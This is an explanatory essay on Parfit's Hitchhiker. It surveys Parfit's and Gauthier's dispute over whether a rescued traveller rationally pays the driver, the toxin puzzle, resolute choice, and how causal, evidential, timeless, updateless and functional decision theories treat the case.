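# Is it irrational to pay the driver after the rescue? The objection in Parfit's Hitchhiker and the replies to it

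## Why would a self-interested person refuse to pay once rescued?

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment about what people have reason to do. A traveller stranded in a desert needs a lift from a passing driver but has no money with her. The driver will take her only if he believes that she will pay him afterwards. Once she is safe, though, she already has what she wanted, and paying him looks like a pure loss. If that makes paying irrational, and if the driver can tell what she will do, then he will rescue her only if she is irrational enough to pay.

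Derek Parfit published the case in 1984, and philosophers and decision theorists have argued about it since. Much of the argument is about when to judge the payment. Before the rescue, it is very much in the traveller's interest to be someone who will pay, but once she knows she is safe, handing over the money does nothing for her.

### Parfit's case and the later version

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used the case to examine the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his own life go as well as possible for him. He has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him. Someone who lives by S need not be selfish, since he may love his family and spend most of his day acting on that love. Parfit calls him "never self-denying" because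 he never does what he believes will be worse for him, whatever other desires he acts on.

Parfit wanted to show that this disposition can be bad for the person who has it. His first example was Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would find her work boring and be even less happy. This example depends on the view that happiness is what makes a life go well, so Parfit gave the desert example for readers who reject that view.

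The narrator's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops a stranger, the only other driver there, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay now, but promises to pay when they arrive. He is also transparent, meaning that he cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he is never self-denying, so he would break his promise once home, when paying would make him worse off. The stranger can see this too and does not believe him, so the narrator spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him, the stranger would have driven him home.

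Later writers raised the stakes from a bad night to death, and replaced a traveller whose blushes reveal a lie with a driver who is an expert at reading faces. In the 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a traveller running out of water and a driver who charges $100 for the lift. The driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the price at $1,000 and values the traveller's life at $1,000,000. Its driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and has no way to enforce payment. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same two sums, as does the discussion below.

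The change of stakes doesn't affect the logic, provided that the lift is worth more to the traveller than the reward costs her, but it does affect how the case feels. A night in the desert could be put down to bad luck, whereas dying to save $1,000 seems to be the fault of whatever theory led to it.

### The objection, step by step

The argument against paying has five steps, and they rest on different kinds of support.

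1. In town, paying costs the traveller $1,000 and brings her nothing. This is part of the description of the case.
2. A rational, self-interested person does not do what will only cost her, so in town she will refuse. This is a claim about rationality.
3. In the desert she can foresee this, so she knows that she will refuse. This is psychology: she has to understand herself and anticipate her later reasoning.
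4. Because she knows that she will refuse, she cannot sincerely promise to pay. This is also about psychology, specifically about what a person is able to intend.
5. The driver sees that the promise is insincere and leaves. This rests on his skill, and on his being unwilling to drive her for nothing.

If all five hold, a rational, self-interested person who cannot deceive others cannot credibly promise to pay the $1,000, so the driver leaves her and she dies.

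A self-interested person would refuse to pay largely because of the order of events. Ordinary prudence means giving something up now for a benefit later, as when someone saves for old age. But Academian and Heighn point out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that in the desert, the sacrifice comes after the benefit. By the time the traveller has to pay, she already has the rescue that made paying attractive.

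Travellers who will pay do better on average even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose that his 99% accuracy applies equally to honest and dishonest promises, and count death as zero. A traveller who will pay can then expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, while one who promises but will refuse can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The payer keeps her advantage until the driver's accuracy falls to about 50.03%. These calculations compare how the two kinds of traveller can expect to fare, but do not settle what either should do on reaching town.

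Preston Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that talk of sincerity is not strictly necessary, because the traveller's present beliefs matter to the driver only as evidence of what she will do. Her honest belief that she will pay gives him no reason to rescue her if he expects her to change her mind in town, and he might rescue a liar if he expects her to relent. Greene would therefore define transparency as being reliably predictable. For example, the traveller might have a 90% chance of rescue if she would in fact pay and a 10% chance if she would not.

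He finds the same structure in David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by harvesting both fields together. But the farmer who gets help first then has no reason to return it. The other farmer expects this and doesn't help, so they both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security". Neither farmer needs to read the other's face, because they know how little kindness they have for each other.

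Of the five steps, a defender of paying has to dispute the claim about rationality. If one of the others were false, the traveller might get home, but only because she failed to think ahead or the driver misjudged her, and neither would show that paying is rational.

### Why causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing

S is not the only theory on which a rational traveller refuses. The two standard theories of rational choice agree with it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, given what one already knows. Yudkowsky and Soares treat both as ways of maximising expected utility, which they write, in slightly simplified form, as

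EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, *U(o)* is the value of an outcome *o* to her, and *P(a ↪ o; x)* is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that she does *a* after observing *x*. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. CDT and EDT differ over what it means to suppose that she does *a*. In EDT, *P(a ↪ o; x)* is the ordinary conditional probability *P(o | x, a)*, the probability of the outcome given that she has observed *x* and does *a*. In CDT, it is the probability that the outcome would follow if she did *a* and everything the act cannot influence stayed the same.

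Both calculations advise the rescued traveller not to pay, although they give opposite advice in some well-known puzzles. She has already observed that she is in the city, so on either calculation she has $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

A follower of CDT refuses because nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. A follower of EDT also refuses, which is more surprising because she cares about what her acts indicate as well as what they cause, and being a payer is excellent evidence of having been rescued. Yudkowsky explains her reasoning in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online entry from 2016. She can already see that she is in the city, so paying would give her no further good news about being there, only the news that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can predict their refusal while still in the desert, so neither can honestly tell the driver that she will pay.

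An unselfish traveller can face the same problem. Greene notes that standard decision theory applies to moral aims as well as self-interested ones. A traveller who planned to give her $1,000 to famine relief, and thought it would do more good there than with the driver, would have the same reason not to pay him and the same trouble getting a lift.

### Why the traveller cannot simply decide to pay

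A natural reply is that a self-interested traveller would simply decide to keep her promise to pay, because that decision would get her the lift.

Parfit considered this reply and rejected it. His narrator knows that, once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what will be worse for him. So he knows that he will not pay, and Parfit held that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the narrator finds that he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying. Parfit also assumed that he would believe this only if it were true. On that assumption, a narrator who can decide to pay has a different disposition from the man in the example, and Parfit's point was that a different disposition would be better for him.

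The added assumption matters more than its one sentence in the book suggests. Without it, the narrator could sincerely think himself reformed, ride home, discover that he hadn't changed and keep the money, as people sometimes do. In Yudkowsky's later version, the driver's skill prevents this. The driver can ask further questions, such as whether the traveller has really thought through what she will do, and watch her face as she answers. If the driver can see that she would abandon her resolution in town, the resolution is no use to her.

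Parfit's argument seems sound for the person he describes, but it shows only that someone who is never self-denying cannot decide to pay. The conclusion that a rational person cannot decide to pay requires assuming that rational people are never self-denying, which repeats the claim about rationality.

### Why courts, bonds, reputations and honesty change the problem

Many ordinary devices would get the traveller home, such as signing an enforceable contract or handing over her passport as a bond. Greene explains that these do not answer the objection because they change the decision problem. He defines a decision problem as the available acts, their possible outcomes, and the value and probability of each outcome. Changing any of these produces a different problem.

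If a court would make refusal cost the traveller more than $1,000, paying is cheaper, and S, CDT and EDT all recommend it. If she could take a drug in the desert that would force her to pay later, her choice would be whether to take the drug, and a self-interested person would gladly take it. Neither case shows what she should do in town when there is no court and no drug, so writers on the problem take care to rule them out. Yudkowsky's driver, for instance, says he does not want the bother of small claims court.

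Like a court, reputation can give the traveller a self-interested reason to pay. If the driver will talk and she will need other people's trust again, refusing may leave her worse off in the long run than paying the $1,000. Parfit observed that a self-interested person will often do better to keep a promise so that she still appears trustworthy. The puzzle arises only if the traveller can break her promise without any such consequence.

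Honesty is harder to set aside because it is part of the traveller's character, not her circumstances. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his reader would probably keep the promise, then asks whether an ideal selfish agent would survive. Greene stipulates that the traveller doesn't care about keeping promises or rewarding people who help her. This stipulation is needed because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved her life, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these moral overtones influence people's intuitions about the case.

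A traveller can be honest in two ways, and only one of them removes the problem. She might hate breaking promises so much that the guilt would be worse for her than losing $1,000. Paying is then in her interest, and there is nothing left to explain. Or she might be disposed to pay even though paying is still, all things considered, worse for her. Parfit draws this distinction when discussing prisoner's dilemmas, situations in which each person does better by making the selfish choice, yet everyone does worse if everyone makes it. In his view, acquiring the second kind of disposition solves the practical problem, because she gets her lift, but leaves open the theoretical question of whether she acts rationally when she pays.

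### What Parfit concluded from the case

Parfit called a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them less well overall. He was not interested in cases caused by incompetence, such as a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it but keeps getting caught. The thief is following S badly, which is no objection to S. The narrator in the desert never chooses an act that is worse for him than another he could choose, yet he ends up worse off because of the kind of person he is. Parfit thought something similar was probably true of most people during most of their lives.

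Parfit denied that S refutes itself. According to S, being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but the aim S gives each person is that their life go well, not that they have a rational disposition. If the disposition gets in the way of that aim, S implies that they should get rid of it if they can, and that keeping it would be irrational. Parfit compared S to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor's advice was not at fault.

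One could object that people become never self-denying because they believe S, so the belief itself causes the harm. Parfit replied that some of these people could change their disposition and still believe S. Under S, they should do so, and any harm comes from their failure to comply. Others could change their disposition only by coming to believe a different theory of rationality, and under S they should acquire that belief. Parfit thought this did not refute S either. He postponed the case of people who can change neither their disposition nor their beliefs. His defence of S seems right as far as it goes, but it is little help to a traveller who has five minutes with the driver and no way to change her character.

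Adams (1989) summarises the results of Parfit's comparison of three theories. The self-interest theory (S) is self-defeating in at least one way. So is consequentialism, the moral theory that the ultimate aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. Only the third theory, common-sense morality, fails in its own terms.

Parfit held that if the traveller had made herself trustworthy and then paid, the payment would still be irrational under S, even though it was rational of her to become someone who pays. He called this "rational irrationality", and he did not present the desert case as a proof that one should pay. He eventually rejected S, but his main arguments against it come in a later part of the book and concern rationality and time. He also allowed that there might be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for oneself.

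## If it is rational to become someone who pays, is it rational to pay?

Parfit thought it would be rational for the traveller to make herself trustworthy in the desert but irrational for her to pay in town. The philosopher David Gauthier thought both would be rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if it is rational to be trustworthy, it is also rational to do what a trustworthy person does.

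### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier started with an agent who wants to do as well as she can for herself, and asked what sort of agent does best. He did not assume that she cares about other people. He accepted that keeping an agreement can leave her worse off than breaking it, and that she may know this when she keeps it.

He compared two kinds of maximizer. A "straightforward maximizer" always chooses the act with the best expected results for her, much like Parfit's never self-denying person. A "constrained maximizer" usually does the same, but she keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain more by breaking them. His argument for constrained maximization has four steps when applied to the traveller.

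1. People are translucent, meaning that they cannot always hide their intentions. The driver, with his 99% accuracy, sees through almost everyone.
2. People avoid making agreements with those they expect to cheat. A constrained maximizer therefore gets lifts that a straightforward maximizer misses.
3. These agreements are worth more than it costs to keep them, so trustworthiness is the more advantageous disposition. In the desert it is worth far more to the traveller than the $1,000 it will cost her.
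4. An act is rational if it expresses the most advantageous disposition. Paying expresses trustworthiness, so paying is rational.

Parfit had pointed out that it would be even better to seem trustworthy while remaining never self-denying. Gauthier answers by appealing to translucency, which is a good answer in the traveller's case because she has only a 1% chance of fooling the driver.

Parfit could accept the first three steps for this traveller, but he rejected the fourth. That step depends on what Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) called the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices. Darwall traced the dispute to different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life go well, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so the two judgments can differ, whereas Gauthier starts with an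 ideal of the rational person and asks what she would choose. Darwall saw a tension in Gauthier's view, because Gauthier identifies the rational disposition by how well it serves the agent's interests, and anyone can apply that standard directly to the act of paying.

### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit's main example of a disposition that is rational to acquire but irrational to act on is a case he named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into the narrator's house and threatens to shoot the children one by one unless the narrator opens his safe within five minutes. The police are too far away to arrive in time. Opening the safe may not save the family, because the robber has a reason to kill anyone who could describe his car. So the narrator drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill his children because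 he loves them, and when the robber tortures him, he asks him to continue because it is agony. Threats no longer work on the narrator, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit thought that, on any plausible theory, taking the drug was rational but the behaviour that followed was not. Gauthier objected that it was the crazy behaviour that convinced the robber, so the behaviour was good for the narrator and rational on anyone's view.

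Parfit therefore changed the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), so that the robber sees the narrator take the drug and already knows what it does. When the narrator then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, or beats his children because he loves them, he achieves nothing. Gauthier's principle still makes these acts rational, provided that they do less harm than the benefit of being temporarily mad. Gauthier was willing to say that ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and that "rationality" was a technical term in this debate. Parfit replied that he had been asking about rationality in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier could not win by redefining the word.

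This seems a strong objection to the general principle, but it is weaker evidence about the traveller. The robber leaves because threats no longer work on the narrator, and the burnt manuscripts play no part in that. The driver stops because he expects $1,000. Parfit did not think such a difference mattered. In his view, a policy of being trustworthy succeeds through the disposition alone, and the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". The lift is over by the time the traveller pays, but it is a little odd to call the payment a side-effect when the disposition helped her only because it led the driver to expect that payment.

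### The coconut and three versions of the principle

Parfit's other main example is about a disposition that stops being useful. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could kill them both, habitually carries out his threats, and tries to use this to enslave the other. The second man protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores every threat whatever the consequences, so that there is no point in threatening him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer gives him a coconut.

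Parfit used this case against three versions of Gauthier's principle. They give different conditions for its being rational to act on a disposition:

- (A) The agent acquired the disposition because she reasonably believed that doing so would make her life go better.
- (B) She has reason to believe that acquiring it did make her life go better.
- (C) She has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now.

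Under (A), the threat-ignorer should keep his coconut and die, because he had a good reason to become a threat-ignorer and was unlucky. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion ("We are unmoved") but later retreated to (B), which seems to help because once the man hears the threat, he can see that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake.

Parfit then supposed that the man would have died some years ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. His disposition has given him extra years of life, so acquiring it was good for him on the whole even if it kills him today. Under (B), he should again refuse to give up the coconut. Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. This blocks the reply that death is hardly worse than slavery. It is hard to see why a benefit he received years ago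 should give him a reason to die now. Of the three versions, only (C) avoids this result.

Paying the driver is rational under (A), because the traveller reasonably expected trustworthiness to get her out of the desert. It is also rational under (B), because trustworthiness did get her out, and even after paying she is $999,000 better off than if she had been left there. The two versions would have different implications only if she learned something surprising, such as that the driver would have taken her for nothing. Becoming trustworthy would then have gained her nothing, and paying would cost her $1,000, so paying would still be rational under (A) but not under (B).

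Under (C), paying appears irrational. Once the traveller is in town, being trustworthy brings her no further benefit, and she would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to walk away with her money. Parfit concluded that Gauthier had shown, at most, that trustworthiness is in people's interests while they are negotiating agreements. The argument may still apply to people who are keeping one agreement while negotiating another, but the traveller has no other agreement to consider. Gauthier therefore needs a principle that supports paying the driver without supporting death over a coconut, and none of these three principles meets that requirement.

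MacIntosh (1989) raised a similar difficulty in *Two Gauthiers?*. Once a disposition has won the other person's cooperation, the reasoning that favoured acquiring it favours dropping it. According to *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013), Gauthier once replied in a letter that someone whose commitments lapse in this way does not have the most advantageous disposition, because others will know that her commitments are empty. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) thinks it "perverse" to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one just because the situation arises.

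This is probably the best reply to (C). The driver wanted to know what the traveller would be like in town, so trustworthiness that ended on arrival would have been useless to her. But this shows only that she needed the traveller to have a lasting disposition. MacIntosh argued that the need for permanence explains why people might be glad to bind themselves beforehand, but does not make the later acts rational. He thought they should "experience a chafing at the bit" when the time comes to act.

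Gauthier could reply that a truly trustworthy traveller is unable to refuse, and that it cannot be rational to do the impossible. Parfit considered this reply too. If only her own character stops her from refusing, that may protect her from some criticism, but it does not make paying rational. If it did, it would also be rational for a threat-ignorer to die because he could not bring himself to hand over the coconut.

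### Is a useful belief about rationality a true one?

In the original version of his argument, Gauthier began by accepting S, the self-interest theory. He then argued that people would do better if they stopped believing S and believed his own view instead. According to S, people should do whatever is best for themselves, so they should make this change. Gauthier concluded that his view was true.

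Parfit credits this objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. S and Gauthier's view conflict about whether acts like paying the driver are rational, so they cannot both be true. If S is true, Gauthier's view is false, and if S is false, it doesn't matter what S recommends believing. So S's recommendation to believe Gauthier's view is no evidence for that view.

Dean thinks Gauthier can escape this dilemma. S and constrained maximization give the same advice whenever an agent can treat her own behaviour as the only variable, and she may be able to choose a disposition in those circumstances, before she deals with anyone else. S could then be correct about that choice while constrained maximization is correct overall. This removes the contradiction, but it limits S to certain choices, whereas Parfit's S covers all of them. Dean also grants that a harder problem remains, which is to show why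 a theory should be faulted when its followers do badly.

Gauthier later dropped S as a premise and argued for his view directly. Parfit thought the new argument still relied on the benefits of accepting the view. Such benefits give people a practical reason to make themselves believe the view, but they are not evidence that it is true. Gauthier had himself imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that a rewarded belief could still be false. Parfit supposed that the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

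The traveller may also gain little by adopting Gauthier's view. S already implies that she should become trustworthy if she can. The theories disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she pays. That disagreement matters in the desert if she cannot become disposed to pay while thinking it irrational to pay. Gauthier made a similar claim about nuclear retaliation. Parfit replied that people can sometimes acquire a disposition they think it irrational to act on, as the man with the drug does. When they can't, they have to persuade themselves that an act that is pointless and bad for them is rational, which may be no easier.

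### Why Gauthier kept assurances and gave up threats

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) offered a different defence, using Hume's example of the harvest. A farmer plans to sell up and move to Florida as soon as his crops are in. He needs his neighbour's help and is a poor liar, so he does best to give a sincere assurance that he will help in return. He can do so only if he believes that he will have sufficient reason to honour it. He would do even better if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it. That could happen, but he cannot plan it, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to keep it. The best plan he can choose therefore includes helping his neighbour.

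Gauthier's larger claim was that an agent should judge a way of deliberating by all its consequences, including the opportunities it opens up. A way of deliberating that lets the traveller sincerely assure the driver that she will pay gets her out of the desert, so it is rational, and so is the payment it leads to. Parfit's side might answer that deliberation should aim at the best act, just as inquiry should aim at the truth. Gauthier rejected this comparison because truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how people reason, and he saw no reason to think that individual acts have a similar standard. Much of the dispute depends on whether they do.

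Under his new theory, an agent should commit herself to an act only if she expects that committing to it and then doing it will leave her better off than making no commitment. When the time comes, she should do it only if this is still true. The traveller meets both conditions, because she would have died if she had not committed herself to paying.

A failed threat does not pass this test. Suppose that a country threatens nuclear retaliation and its enemy attacks anyway. Retaliating would make things worse than if the country had never made the threat, so its leaders should not retaliate. Gauthier also held that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the leaders cannot rationally make a sincere threat. His earlier theory had allowed both the threat and the retaliation. The new one avoids that result, but like (B), it compares the agent's position with where she would have been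 without the commitment. Parfit's revised coconut case, in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life, therefore seems to be a problem for it as well.

MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier can accept assurances while rejecting threats. Both eventually require the agent to give up something she could have had, and they differ only in how much. If an enemy will certainly attack unless threatened, and a sincere threat would almost certainly prevent the attack, people who can make threats will probably do better than people who can't. Doing better was Gauthier's own standard for good deliberation. MacIntosh adds that a leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. On Gauthier's new theory, she should do this because it would be advantageous, but she also shouldn't, because it would give her a forbidden intention.

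These criticisms concern threats, but MacIntosh's earlier objection applies to paying the driver. He argues that after the rescue, Gauthier's new theory would support forming a fresh intention to refuse, since the traveller still has her original desires. His solution is for her to change those desires before she promises, so that she cares more about keeping her word than about the money. Paying would then be what she most wants to do, so the original puzzle would no longer apply to her, just as it wouldn't if she hated breaking promises strongly enough.

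### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that separates intending from acting more sharply. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she wins, she will get the money before it is time to drink, and she will then be free to change her mind. Kavka thought she could not win, because she knows that tomorrow she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and she cannot intend to do something she believes is so irrational.

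Gauthier thought that she could form the intention and should then drink. He argued that people who found this mad would surely spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouths set to release the toxin in the morning, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would earn them the same million without the unpleasant night. Kavka's side can agree that deciding to drink would be the better method, if it were possible, and still deny that drinking is rational.

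Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. He accepts that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, and that intending and then drinking is better than doing neither. But Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course, and Levy argues that he should judge the drinking in the same way, by comparing it with not drinking. Drinking only adds a day of pain. By the same reasoning, promising and paying is better than staying in the desert, but once the hitchhiker is in town, paying leaves him $1,000 worse off than not paying.

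This seems enough to show that Gauthier has not proved his case, but it is less convincing as a proof that drinking or paying is irrational. Levy presumes that an act has to be justified on its own merits unless someone shows otherwise, and Gauthier denies that it does. The toxin is also a harder case for Gauthier than the desert. The billionaire is paying for an intention and does not care whether anyone drinks, whereas the driver wants his $1,000. Someone could consistently refuse to drink the toxin and think that the traveller should pay.

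The philosopher Edward McClennen defended acts like paying the driver by appealing to plans. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he treated Gauthier's claim about cooperative dispositions as independent of Gauthier's theory of fair agreements. McClennen's own proposal, resolute choice, concerns plans that a person will later be tempted to abandon. A "myopic" chooser ignores the coming temptation. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees it and considers only plans that she will still want to carry out, so in the desert she gives up on the lift. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and later carries it out because she adopted it, so she promises to pay and then pays.

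According to Levy, McClennen saw the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem within one person. In the desert, the traveller needs her later self to cooperate by paying, and that later self is alive only because the driver could count on her to do so. But once she is in town, breaking her plan to pay will not undo the rescue.

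## Can choosing a policy instead of an act make paying rational?

Gauthier and McClennen both relied on a disposition or plan that the traveller brings with her from the desert. Their critics could agree that it was rational to have the disposition or make the plan, and still ask why she should act on it in town. Other writers try to avoid this difficulty by changing how she evaluates the payment. They hold that she should pay even if she never promised anything and has no settled habit of keeping her word.

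### How the traveller reasons in town

The first version was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he told agents to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The traveller's computation is the reasoning that takes her from "I am in town" to a decision about the money. Yudkowsky points out that the result of this reasoning determines both whether she pays and what she foresees in the desert about whether she will pay, which the driver can read in her face. In town, she thinks that if her reasoning led to refusal, she would have died in the desert, so she gives refusing a very low value and pays.

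Earlier the same month, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had described what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. To choose, the algorithm works out what would happen if it and every equivalent algorithm, wherever they are running, returned each possible output on that input. It never explicitly discards the possibilities that its observations rule out.

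In Dai's first example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who follows UDT pays if the coin lands heads, even though she now gets nothing for it, because a policy of paying on heads gains $4,950 on average. Paying is easier to accept in the hitchhiker's case, because the policy has already saved the person who pays.

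*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later form of UDT in which the agent first finds the best complete policy, a rule that assigns an act to each situation she might observe. She then does whatever the policy assigns to the situation she is in. The traveller's best policy includes paying $1,000 on seeing that she is in the city, and she does not redo the calculation when she sees it.

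Functional decision theory (FDT) came later. A follower of FDT asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too. Neither affects the other, but both compute the same function, so both answers depend on what that function yields. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence". A coincidence does not count. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second.

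On this view, the driver's prediction and the traveller's decision are related like the two sums. The driver can make mistakes, just as a calculator can malfunction, but this only weakens the dependence. It is less clear whether someone reading a face computes anything like the traveller's decision, and critics have argued that FDT gives no definite answer in such cases. Yudkowsky's account of the driver helps a little, because the traveller works out in the desert what she will do and the driver only has to read the result.

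The difference from CDT is easiest to see in the two formulas for expected utility, which in simplified form are:

CDT: E[U | do(act = a), x]

FDT: E[U | do(f(x) = a)]

Here *x* is what the traveller has observed, *f* is her decision function, and *do* means supposing that something takes a certain value and working out what else would change. In the first formula, she holds fixed that she is in town while she compares acts, whereas in the second, being in town is only the input to *f*. When she supposes that *f* yields "refuse" on the input "I am in town", she also supposes that the driver foresaw this and left her in the desert.

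She knows that her decision in town cannot causally affect the driver's earlier prediction, but she thinks it is a mistake to imagine deciding differently while imagining that a good predictor of her decision still predicted the same thing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* adds that "What will happen if I refuse?" and "What would have happened if I had refused?" are the same question, because both are about what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output. If that is right, it makes no difference that she is deciding after the rescue. A causal decision theorist would deny that this is the question she should ask.

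### Two calculations for the same payment

Judged from the desert, with a driver who is 99% accurate, the policy of paying is worth $989,010 and the policy of refusing $10,000, a difference of $979,010. The two policies are equally good when the driver's accuracy, *p*, satisfies

999,000*p* = 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The driver needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the fare is tiny compared with the value of the traveller's life. A higher fare would require more accuracy, and if the fare were worth half as much to her as the rescue, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

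In town, she takes her rescue as given, so refusing is better by $1,000 and the driver's accuracy no longer appears in the calculation.

Both sets of figures are correct. A causal decision theorist can agree that the policy of paying is worth $979,010 more, and a follower of FDT can agree that someone who refuses once in town keeps an extra $1,000. They disagree about which calculation should guide the hitchhiker at the cash machine. The arithmetic can't settle that, but it does show how much depends on which calculation a person is disposed to use.

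### The problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares support paying by comparing it with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, an agent can take two boxes or only one. Box A visibly contains $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in it only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A. In the variant, which they credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The question is whether an agent who sees both boxes full should leave the $1,000.

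Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this is "precisely equivalent" to the hitchhiker's decision. Seeing that box B is full corresponds to arriving in town, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver. The two problems differ slightly, because an agent who finds box B empty can still take $1,000 from box A, whereas a traveller left in the desert has nothing more to decide. This difference doesn't affect which policy is better.

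Yet many people think that the traveller should pay and that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, quite apart from the moral overtones of refusing to pay, people picture money left lying in a box in Newcomb's problem and dying in the desert in Parfit's Hitchhiker. They conclude that it is hard to trust intuitions that depend so much on presentation. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky mentions another likely influence, which is that the driver has an ordinary reason for acting as he does, while Newcomb's predictor seems to be running a strange experiment.

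The comparison can also be used against paying. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion, treats taking both transparent boxes as rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, and a reader who agrees should apparently refuse to pay the driver too. Causal decision theorists also still defend taking both boxes in the original puzzle, as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) does. So if the traveller has no moral reason to pay, the equivalence seems to show that people should treat the two cases alike, but not whether they should pay and take one box or refuse and take both.

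### Would a rational traveller need to bind herself?

A traveller who follows CDT would gladly bind herself in the desert to pay the driver, by a contract or a drug that forces her to pay. For the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates that an agent who follows CDT or EDT can expect about $11,000, but $990,010 if she can bind herself beforehand to leave the $1,000 when the other box is full.

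Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against CDT. They argue that if it is rational for the traveller to bind herself to paying, it should also be rational for her to act predictably as though she had. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, and she may never get the chance to do it. A traveller who follows UDT or FDT does not need to bind herself, because she will pay anyway.

A decision theory is reflectively consistent if its followers would not choose to replace it or bind themselves to act against it. CDT is not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky's longer 2010 paper, also called *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that in a large class of problems, followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a timeless agent if they could.

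Timeless agents may not always be satisfied with their own theory either. In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reader described a game in which such an agent scores 6 by sending a CDT program to play for it but only 5 by sending a program like itself. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on the algorithm it uses. Parfit's Hitchhiker meets this condition because the driver cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay, not why.

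Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory is inconsistent over time and see nothing irrational in that. Others blame the situation. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. On this view, the traveller's death in the desert would show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that CDT is mistaken.

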